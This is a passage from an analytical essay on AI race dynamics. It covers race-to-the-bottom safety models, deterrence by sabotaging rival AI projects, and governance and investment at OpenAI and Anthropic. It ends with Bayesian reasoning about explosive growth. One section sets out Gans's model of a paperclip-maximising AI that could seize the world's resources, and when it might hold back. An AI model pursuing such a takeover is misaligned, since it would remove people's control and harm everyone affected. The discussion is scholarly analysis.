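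If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When *µ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own abilities, and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any abilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
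|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity and fewer teams each make the race safer in every column. More surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' abilities makes it more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to stay in the race. When all abilities are public, the leading team can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. If it is ahead by 0.2 and enmity (*e*) is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

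The race also gets safer as *µ* rises, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. If *µ* is high enough and teams know only their own abilities, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took chances.

The percentages aren't forecasts. The model has only one race, the winner takes everything, and the teams can't make agreements. In the model, skipping precautions always saves time, whereas a real company might lose months after a serious accident. But the model shows that a race can be very dangerous even if every team dislikes disasters and nobody makes a mistake.

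### Is racing in a country's interest?

People who want their country to race often describe something like the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view with a payoff of 4 for racing alone, 3 each if both sides hold back, 2 each if both race, and 0 for holding back while the other side races. A country then does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

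Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think two of these numbers are too high. They lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race, because a race makes catastrophes more likely. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring dominance.

Even with the new numbers, racing is never the worse choice. It gives the same payoff as holding back if the rival holds back, and a higher one if the rival races. Their case for holding back therefore depends on the claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. If racing is certain to provoke the rival, it brings a payoff of 1. Holding back brings 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average if the chance of the rival holding back is more than one in three. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, so the exact threshold doesn't mean much. The disagreement is largely about whether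 restraint would influence the rival, and neither side has strong evidence on that.

In a mathematical model from RAND, an American research organisation, countries also decide whether to speed up by weighing the benefits they expect from being first against the risks they expect. Even a mistaken belief about either could therefore start a race.

### Attacking before it is too late

A country that expects to lose the race might try to stop its rival instead. Suppose two countries are equally strong, and a war would give each an even chance of controlling everything but destroy 20% of what they were fighting over. Fighting now is then worth 40% of the total to each. If one country's AI will soon make it so strong that its rival can expect to keep only 9%, the rival does better by attacking at once, unless it can be sure of keeping at least 40% in peace.

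The stronger country would be willing to promise the weaker one 40%, since war would harm both. But once the stronger country has grown, nobody can make it keep the promise. For this reason, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the main dangers of a race.

Nuclear weapons make such a war much less attractive. If the war would destroy 95% of everything, fighting would be worth only 2.5% to the weaker country, so it would do better to accept its 9%. It would still have a strong reason to look for a way to stop its rival without starting a war.

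*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using such threats to maintain a stable peace. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a country that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligent AI could expect rivals to sabotage its project. They might start with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Countries that expected this would not try to gain a monopoly. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War.

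One objection is that the threat isn't believable, and a country that doesn't believe it has no reason to slow down. Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), examined the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, one of them argues that neither the United States nor China could carry out the necessary strikes without nuclear weapons.

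The line that a country must not cross is also unclear, because AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Wildeford concludes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM doesn't work like nuclear deterrence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* likewise finds that the current proposal doesn't meet the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clear limit and a believable response.

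Countries would also need to know what their rivals were doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that countries could miss a real breakthrough or mistake ordinary work for one. Suppose a dangerous project exists in one year out of ten, and spies detect it 90% of the time but raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Half of all alarms would then be false, and any of them could lead to an attack. In the race model, better knowledge of rivals leads teams to cut safety, so the openness that deterrence needs could make a race more dangerous if deterrence failed.

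Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might buy time but couldn't stop AI permanently, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let a country build dangerous AI without a huge data centre that others could target. Better security could also make the situation less stable, because missiles would be the only threat left if hacking and covert sabotage stopped working.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that powerful countries would probably threaten sabotage anyway, because none would let a rival gain an insurmountable lead without trying to stop it. If so, it makes sense to agree on rules that keep the threats from escalating. This argument is a good reason to prepare for sabotage, but it doesn't show that the threats would work.

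Countries could instead try to make losing the race less terrible. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest making a country's AI industry more resilient, so that the country could withstand AGI arriving elsewhere without having to win or strike first. Another RAND paper argues that countries that lose the sprint to advanced AI could later overtake the winner if they coped better with the accidents and disruption AI causes. A country can adopt this approach without anyone else's agreement, but it would fail if the first country to succeed could dominate the rest within months.

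### Reasons to hold back

A lead in AI gives a country power only if it can control the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that very rapid progress is the most likely way to gain a decisive lead, but also makes losing control more likely. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman conclude that a race would increase the risks of losing control, of a great-power war and of damage to liberal democracy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*.

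This gives rivals a common interest, but it may not be enough to stop them from racing. Suppose a country is certain to win a race that carries a 40% chance of losing control. It could instead make a deal that splits the gains equally and cuts that chance to 10%. If half the gains are worth half as much as all of them, racing is worth 60% of the total and the deal only 45%, so the country races. But if the country's gamma is 2, becoming 500 times richer is almost as good as becoming 1,000 times richer, so the deal is worth nearly 90% and the country should take it.

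Deals to share the gains should therefore appeal much more to leaders who want prosperity than to leaders who want to be on top. Uncertainty about who would win also makes a deal more appealing. If each country has only an even chance of winning, racing is worth 30% to each, so even leaders who value every extra gain equally should prefer the deal.

Each side still has to believe that the other will keep its word after the AI works. They could share control from the start instead of only promising to share profits, for example by requiring both countries' approval to run the largest data centres. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams into joint projects, which leaves fewer competitors and gives them less reason to fear one another. Forethought suggests that AI might one day help countries make commitments they can't break, though nobody has shown how to do this between governments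 that distrust each other.

The economist Joshua Gans gives a reason why even a ruthless AI might hold back in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He imagines a "jungle" in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. A superintelligent AI there wants only to make paperclips and starts with no power. If it became strong enough, it could take all the world's resources and turn them into paperclips.

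Gans assumes that the paperclip AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. This specialist would become stronger than the paperclip AI and take the resources for itself, leaving no paperclips, so the paperclip AI never switches it on. The paperclip AI does switch on research AIs, because they have no power and it can refuse to give them resources. People who fear losing control of AI therefore have less to fear from the paperclip AI than they think, because it has the same problem of keeping control of a more powerful AI.

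Gans acknowledges that both assumptions could be wrong. The AI might be able to make itself more powerful without creating a separate AI, and keep its original goal. Or it might be much better than people at building successors that serve its goal. In either case, it could still take over.

The same reasoning applies to people deciding whether to build an AI they might not be able to control, but Gans's model leaves out rivals who might build it first. Suppose a ruler has 10 units of resources and could switch on an AI that would bring 100. The ruler has only a 5% chance of keeping control of it and would otherwise be left with nothing. Switching it on is worth 5 units on average, so the ruler should leave it off. But if a rival is about to take the 10 units anyway, leaving it off is worth nothing, and a ruler who counts only resources would switch it on.

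## What investors, founders and governments have done

People who expect AI to bring almost unlimited wealth or power should sometimes act differently from people who expect a large but ordinary business. For example, they might give up a lot of money to keep control, or fight for a right to returns that would otherwise seem impossible. But most of what AI companies do would also make sense if AI were just another profitable technology, because founders of technology companies often keep control and any company builds more when it expects demand to grow. An action is better evidence of extreme expectations if it costs more than ordinary profits could repay.

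OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is the best-documented case because a lawsuit by co-founder Elon Musk made many private emails and notes public.

### The dispute over who would control AGI

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, but by 2017 its founders thought they needed billions of dollars for computing power. In July 2017, the scientist Ilya Sutskever told Musk there was reason to believe AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware, according to emails OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit. He wanted "an overwhelming hardware advantage" and thought OpenAI could set "the initial conditions under which AGI is born" if it had enough funding.

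Nine days later, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI and warned that China would do "whatever it takes" to get OpenAI's work. Greg Brockman, another founder, replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and later a government project, for which he wrote two question marks in place of a date.

The founders then negotiated over who would own and run the for-profit company. According to a message from Shivon Zilis, who passed information between Musk and OpenAI, Musk was close to immovable on owning 50–60% of it. In September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly. He would appoint four directors and the other founders would hold three seats. The board would then grow to 12 members, or to 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". With 16 members, he would have a quarter of the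 votes.

Under a rule in the same email, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors could keep a newcomer out. Musk's four appointees could therefore have held the board at seven members indefinitely. He may have meant to give up control, but the promise was hard to rely on because nobody could have made him keep it.

On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his plan could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They pointed out that he shared their fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, head of the rival company DeepMind, and said it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator instead. They admitted that they had let the prospect of making money within two or three years distract them from the issue of control. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd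 had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. He left the board in February 2018.

These emails are good evidence that the founders saw control of AGI as separate from its profits, and that some of them thought control mattered more. They are weaker evidence about Musk's motives, because OpenAI was the defendant and chose which emails to publish. They also can't show that AGI would bring such power.

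Musk's demands have ordinary explanations too. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he was OpenAI's biggest backer and thought his share of the company should reflect that. According to PBS, he testified that growth would eventually have diluted his majority stake and four seats. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that he didn't believe Musk would have given up control (Quartz, 2026).

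Brockman testified that Musk wanted full control partly to help him raise $80 billion for a settlement on Mars (Reuters, *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial*, 2026). A 55% stake in a company would be worth $80 billion once the company was worth about $145 billion. Several technology companies were already worth more than that in 2017, so this plan didn't depend on unbounded returns. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk also surprised the other founders when they discussed succession by talking about his children controlling AGI, which is harder to explain by ordinary business motives.

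In notes from November 2017, Brockman assumed that Musk would not risk his personal fortune on OpenAI or give up on Mars, and asked why not, if Musk really thought AGI would come first and "change everything". Someone who was sure that AGI would soon be worth far more than every other investment should have been willing to sell almost anything to pay for it. But by his own account, Musk had already supplied about 70% of OpenAI's cash donations. His refusal to give more is consistent with a belief that AGI would be enormously important but that OpenAI would probably fail, which is roughly what he told the others when he left.

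Musk sued OpenAI for $150 billion in damages, to go to a charitable trust, and asked the court to undo the company's for-profit structure, according to Fortune (2026). In May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury found after two hours that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The verdict therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Musk said he planned to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

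### The limit on investors' profits

In March 2019, OpenAI created a company that could take money from investors but capped their returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so an investment of $10 million could return up to $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the company. OpenAI (2019) expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees.

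That clearly shows its leaders took extreme returns seriously. But a limit of 100 times can also affect an ordinary successful company. The investor Peter Thiel put $500,000 into Facebook in 2004 and eventually made over $1 billion, or about 2,000 times his investment. Although Facebook's success didn't involve AGI, a cap of 100 times would have cost him most of his gain.

OpenAI said it set the cap at 100 times because of the risks ahead. If an investor either reaches the cap or loses everything, the investment breaks even on average when the chance of success is one divided by the cap, or 1% at 100 times. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, OpenAI negotiated later caps separately with each investor, and by 2021 Altman described the cap as being in "single digits". At nine times, the highest single-digit cap, an investor needs about an 11% chance of success to break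 even. Lower caps are to be expected as any young company becomes less risky.

Investors' willingness to accept nine times their money is some evidence against the idea that they were mainly after unlimited returns. Someone who expected OpenAI's value to rise 10,000-fold should have been reluctant to accept that, unless they had no better way to invest in AGI. Fortune (2024) suggests that technology companies considering an investment were probably less interested in near-term profit than in keeping access to OpenAI's technology. Apple was already using ChatGPT in its products, reportedly without paying for it.

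The cap may also have loosened. According to press reports that the forum post cites, it would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If those increases compounded, a cap of 100 times the investment would become 619 times after ten years. An investment growing by 20% a year or less would then never reach the cap.

### What Microsoft could lose if OpenAI built AGI

Under a 2019 agreement, Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology "short of A.G.I.", according to Fortune (2019). Microsoft later had a right to 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion investment, Fortune reported in 2024. Microsoft could therefore earn a great deal from OpenAI's products, but it had no assured right to AGI, the most valuable technology OpenAI hoped to make.

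The definition of AGI mattered greatly because OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached it, and that decision would exclude the new system from Microsoft's licence. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. That sum is finite, and a company could earn it without automating all human work.

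In October 2025 the companies changed these terms so that an independent panel would have to confirm any claim that OpenAI had built AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if OpenAI had built it. Microsoft had accepted a contract that excluded AGI in 2019, so its later effort to include AGI could mean that it had begun to take the prospect seriously.

Microsoft could also have been protecting its existing business. It had built OpenAI's models into many of its products, and a vague clause that let a supplier withhold future models would worry any customer. Knowing how much Microsoft would have paid for rights after AGI alone would help to distinguish these motives, but the companies agreed on many terms at once, so outsiders can't tell how much this one was worth.

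### Why OpenAI removed the cap

In a May 2025 letter to employees, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as if there might be one dominant AGI effort, but not in a world with many great AGI companies. There is some logic to this, because a cap would return much of a monopolist's profit to the public, but when companies compete, much of the benefit already goes to customers.

Competition alone would not give investors a reason to want OpenAI's cap on their returns removed, because the cap would not affect them if competition kept their returns below it. They would gain from its removal only if they thought their returns might exceed it. With caps at single-digit multiples of the investment, ordinary success could be enough for that. A simpler explanation for removing the cap is that OpenAI needed a lot of money and its competitors were offering investors normal shares.

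OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all owners now hold the same type of ordinary stock. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant (a right to receive more shares) that becomes valuable if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

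How this affects the nonprofit depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors and employees could have received at most $500 billion under their caps, and would have been paid before the nonprofit.

| Total value to share | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
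| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus the warrant |

The nonprofit does better with 26% of the shares only if the value to share is less than about 1.35 times the total of the caps, whatever that total was. In effect, it gave up part of its claim on extreme success in return for a share of moderate success. The warrant gives some of that claim back, but OpenAI describes the extra equity only as "significant".

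The Foundation kept its control rights. It appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. But when the change took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. If profits and the mission conflicted, mostly the same people would decide for both the Foundation and the company.

This restructuring is weak evidence that investors expect unbounded returns, because they had good reasons to want ordinary shares in any fast-growing company. Giving up something valuable to raise a cap on returns from 1,000 to 10,000 times their investment would have been much stronger evidence, because the higher cap matters only if returns exceed 1,000 times.

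### The windfall clause

A company could also promise to share extreme profits without limiting ordinary ones. In a 2020 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would commit to giving away part of any profits that were very large compared with the world economy.

For example, a company might promise to give away half of any annual profits above 1% of world output. With world output at $120 trillion, the promise would apply to profits above $1.2 trillion a year. A company that made $100 billion in profit would give away nothing, while one that made $3 trillion would give away $900 billion.

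A promise to share extreme profits costs almost nothing to a company that is sure it will never make them, so companies' responses could help reveal what they expect. If they signed readily, they would either consider such profits very unlikely or be willing to share them. If they refused, they might want to keep the chance of extreme returns, or their lawyers might object to any open-ended commitment.

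No leading AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI's cap had a similar purpose and was stricter, since everything above it went to the nonprofit, but OpenAI abandoned it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. The fund therefore benefits from any success, but its percentage doesn't increase if profits become extreme.

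### Anthropic's founders keep control and give away wealth

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. The share structure in its filing separates control from profit more completely than most companies' structures do. Lichtenberg describes five classes of stock, of which the public can buy only Class A.

Anthropic's single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide, but no right to any profit. A company owned by seven founders holds the share. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of them can decide how it votes. If a majority can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' control ends if the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven for 90 days.

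Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share that lets it elect a majority of the directors indefinitely. Anthropic says it designed the trust to keep the trustees, who include former US central bank head Ben Bernanke, free of any financial interest in the company. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trust doesn't run the company day to day, and the founders normally elect the other directors.

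Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the price Anthropic set in November. A founder who kept the pledge would have about $4 billion left. Together the seven own around 9% of the company. If they all gave away 80% of their shares, they would own just under 2% but still have 50.1% of the votes.

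Anthropic's founders can give away their shares and keep control, which an ordinary arrangement for founder control would not allow. Suppose founders own 10% of a company, and their shares carry ten votes each while everyone else's carry one. They have 53% of the votes. If they give away 80% of their shares, and those shares then carry one vote each, the founders' share of the votes falls to 17%.

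This looks like the behavior of people who care more about deciding how AI is used than about getting richer, which would make sense if they expected AI to be extraordinarily powerful. But founders of ordinary companies also want to protect their plans from impatient shareholders. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 US technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Of all companies that went public that year, 41% did, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

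The founders also seem to have given up little money to keep control. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each, above the $70–$78 it had expected. Buyers paid this even though Anthropic had told them in its filing that their votes would generally make no difference. Rejecting a much higher price that came with normal voting rights would have been far better evidence that the founders valued control for unusual reasons.

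The trust is harder to explain as a wish for power, since people who wanted to rule alone would not normally let outsiders choose most of the board. But its independence has limits. In the original design, a large enough majority of stockholders could check the trustees, and the required majority would rise as the technology became more powerful, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

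Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call this check a "kill switch". They argue that it makes sense because guardians can harm investors and damage the mission they are supposed to protect, and they cite the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's as a case where this happened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This arrangement would be tested if the trustees wanted to delay a very profitable but dangerous system, because the founders would have to choose between accepting the delay and using their power to prevent it.

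### How much companies are spending, and why

Brockman said in court that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Reuters. In 2017, Sutskever had thought a fifth of that would pay for all the hardware needed to build AGI. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing shows $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

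Anthropic had $131 billion in cash and took in $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz. Its commitments of about $800 billion are roughly six times its cash and twelve times its annual revenue at that rate. Paying them evenly over ten years would cost $80 billion a year, more than its current annual revenue. Such commitments are sensible only for a company that expects its sales to keep growing.

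Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% in that quarter alone, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by the company's own standards. Even much slower growth could make its commitments affordable within a few years, so they don't mean that it expects unlimited growth.

Anthropic's stock market value can also be explained without unbounded returns. Krudy reports that the sale price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. If investors paid 25 times annual profit, Anthropic would need $60 billion of profit a year to be worth that much. At a 25% profit margin, that would take $240 billion of revenue, about 3.6 times the current rate. Anthropic would reach that revenue in about ten months if it grew 45% a quarter, or in a little over three years at 10% a quarter.

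Many investors may be hoping for much more than this, but we can't tell from the price alone. One investment manager told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes", given how uncertain it was how large the market would be and how well Anthropic could protect its business from competitors. The price nevertheless rose on the first day, according to CBS News in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

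Anthropic's stated plan is better evidence of unusual expectations. According to Mowshowitz, the core of its business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its competitors if it doesn't achieve this. The plan depends on the first two premises of the argument for unbounded returns, but a company might also invest in self-improving AI to avoid losing its present customers, even if it expected competition to remove most of the extra profit.

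Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that investing too little in AI was much riskier than investing too much, partly because Google could use the equipment for other things. In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta accepted that his company might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but he thought it would be worse to build too slowly and be unprepared if superintelligence arrived early.

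Pichai's reason works for ordinary products. Suppose a data centre would lose $3 billion if customers didn't need it, after the company had found other uses for the equipment, and earn $9 billion if they did. If the chance that they need it is *p*, building is worthwhile when

9*p* > 3 × (1 − *p*)

so *p* only has to be above 25%. A company that follows this rule will often build data centres that it turns out not to need, without having made a mistake.

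Zuckerberg's reason can justify far more spending. If being late would cost $900 billion instead of $9 billion, building would be worthwhile at any chance above about 0.3%. The two reasons lead to similar behaviour today because demand for AI is growing quickly, but that would change if sales stopped growing for several years. A company that wanted ordinary profits would cut its spending, while one that expected AGI to determine which companies survive might keep building as long as it could borrow money.

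### What governments have done

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is the US government's main recent agreement with AI companies. Its commitments are voluntary, and it does little to share the profits from AI or to decide who can use it. In December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

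An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the term for AI in general, without changing the legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. The name is therefore not a sign that the government expects something extraordinary.

Outside auditors can tell a government about risks, but hiring them does not give it a seat on a company's board, a share of the profits or the power to shut down a data centre. If a government were convinced that the first company to build AGI would become more powerful than the state, it would probably want more than audits. But the lack of stronger measures is only weak evidence that officials doubt this will happen, because they may disagree among themselves or expect to be able to take control later under emergency powers.

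The rule on chips that took effect on 19 November 2026 has more force. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been able to rent such chips in other countries. The rule closes this gap in export controls, which had restricted where the chips went more than who used them.

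A country that limits such business gives up income to slow a rival. According to the theory of races, this makes sense if the US government cares more about its lead over China than about their combined gains. But governments have restricted sales of useful military technology for decades, and AI is already useful for weapons and cyberattacks, so the United States could have good reasons for the rule even if AI never raised economic growth above 4%.

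A government's treatment of friendly countries would be more informative. A government worried about weapons has little reason to keep chips from a close ally. But if it believed that any country with enough AI could outgrow all the others, it would have a reason to limit how much computing power even Britain or Japan could buy, despite the lost sales and damaged alliances. The November rule is aimed at Chinese companies, as the ordinary military explanation would predict.

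## How strong the evidence must be

People who hear that AI could make the world economy double every year often reply with a line the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous in his 1980 television series *Cosmos*: "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence." The idea goes back at least to 1748, when David Hume wrote that a wise person "proportions his belief to the evidence" and argued that testimony could establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous.

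Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated this with numbers in 1814. A witness who is right nine times out of ten watches someone draw one ball from an urn of 1,000. Suppose the balls carry different numbers and the witness reports number 79. The chance of drawing that ball was only 1 in 1,000, yet we should still be 90% sure of the report, because a mistaken witness could have named any of the other numbers. Now suppose 999 balls are black, one is white, and the witness reports white. In 10,000 draws, the white ball would come out about 10 times and the witness would report it 9 times. A black ball would come out 9,990 times, and the witness would wrongly call it white 999 times. So only 9 of the 1,008 reports of white would be true, or less than 1%.

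A claim is therefore extraordinary if reports of it would come from mistakes much more often than from the truth. A model that predicts explosive growth is a bit like a report of the white ball, since many wrong assumptions can produce that prediction.

The general formula is Bayes's rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a claim starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, its odds are 1 to 999. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 50 raises the odds to 50 to 999, a probability of about 5%. Reaching 50% would require a Bayes factor of 999.

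Two independent pieces of evidence with a factor of 50 each would have a combined factor of 2,500 and raise the probability to 71%. But arguments about AI often aren't independent. For example, Binder's estimates and those of Erdil and Besiroglu both use Carlsmith's figure for the brain's computing power, so if that figure is badly wrong, both sets of estimates will be less accurate.

### Where the starting probability comes from

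How strong the evidence must be depends heavily on the starting probability, or prior. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes two records that bear on the claim that world output will grow by 30% in some year before 2100. The steady growth of the last 150 years suggests a low prior, while the enormous acceleration over the last 10,000 years suggests a higher one. Annual growth in world output first exceeded 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400, and 3% shortly after 1900.

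Someone who relies on the steady record of economic growth will start by giving explosive growth a very low probability. In a survey that Davidson cites, bell curves fitted to experts' forecasts of growth up to 2100 put that probability far below 1%. But the experts saw growth figures only for the twentieth century, and nobody asked them directly about extreme outcomes.

The longer record gives higher priors, but they vary with the assumptions used. The growth rate has risen tenfold twice in about 7,000 years. If such rises happen at random, the chance of another by 2100 is about 2%. If we count only from 1400, there has been one rise in about 626 years, and the chance is 11%. If we instead assume that growth will keep accelerating, we should expect another tenfold rise within decades. One curve that fits the data well reaches infinite output by 2047.

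| Prior | After evidence with a Bayes factor of 5 | Factor of 50 | Factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| 2% | 9% | 51% | 95% |
| 11% | 38% | 86% | 99% |

Two people who agree completely about the evidence can therefore end up at 5% and 86%.

I can't see how to pick one row from history alone. Davidson gives more weight to the steady record for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and more weight to the accelerating record over longer periods. The economist Matt Clancy, debating Besiroglu in Asterisk, accepted that past accelerations are a good reason to give another one some chance, but added that economists don't usually think a sudden influx of intelligence caused any of them. That weakens the analogy with AI, but not enough to bring the prior back down to 1 in 1,000.

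Binder argues that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting no full automation. If so, the record of steady growth is the wrong one to use, and the low prior should apply to full automation instead. Someone who gives full automation a 10% chance, and explosive growth a 60% chance if it happens, should put explosive growth at 6% or a little more. I think Binder is right, but the sceptic still has a good argument that full automation is unlikely, since electricity and computers each took over a great deal of work but nowhere near all of it.

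### Why the two camps don't converge

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 AI experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records, to estimate the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a year before 2100. According to Asterisk, the median AI expert said 25% and the median superforecaster 5%. The participants then read one another's arguments and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. Afterwards the experts' median was still 25% and the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5%. In a follow-up, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's case to its satisfaction, and they didn't converge either.

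Asterisk's explanation is that the arguments are weak, so people stay close to the views they formed from a lifetime of other evidence. That fits most of the result. But the superforecasters roughly halved their odds after a debate, while the experts didn't change theirs, so the two groups also disagreed somewhat about how strong the arguments were.

Researchers also disagree about why growth forecasts differ. Cunningham (2025) collected published forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), he thinks people differ mainly over how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by asking people to forecast growth assuming rapid AI progress, and found that most of the disagreement was about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists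 talk past each other*, likewise attributes much of the disagreement to economists' belief in weak links.

This is also a problem for Binder. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. These forecasts don't contradict what Binder says about full automation, because the scenario doesn't cover all tasks and the survey told respondents that adoption could lag. But they suggest that many economists would keep forecasting slow growth well after the technology had started to look like what he describes.

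### Multiplying a chain of premises

A claim that needs several things to be true can't be more probable than the least probable of them. People easily forget this when each step sounds plausible. Moll and Imas apply this principle when they list five assumptions that must all hold for double-digit growth. If each has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 3%.

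But the assumptions probably aren't independent. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI is so useful that each assumption has a 95% chance of holding, and a 60% chance that it is ordinary and each has a 20% chance. Each assumption still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is 31%, about ten times what it would be if they were independent.

Anyone estimating the probability of a step in a chain should assume that the earlier steps have succeeded, which most people find hard. Someone who says "even if AI could do all the research, robots would take decades" may be imagining robotics research at today's speed. Another mistake is to treat one route as the only one. Self-reproducing machines could bring explosive growth even if AI never sped up research, so a low probability for automated research shouldn't be multiplied into the total. And anyone can make a conclusion look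 very unlikely by splitting the argument into 20 steps and giving each one 80%, which comes to about 1%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

### Looking for signs in the economy

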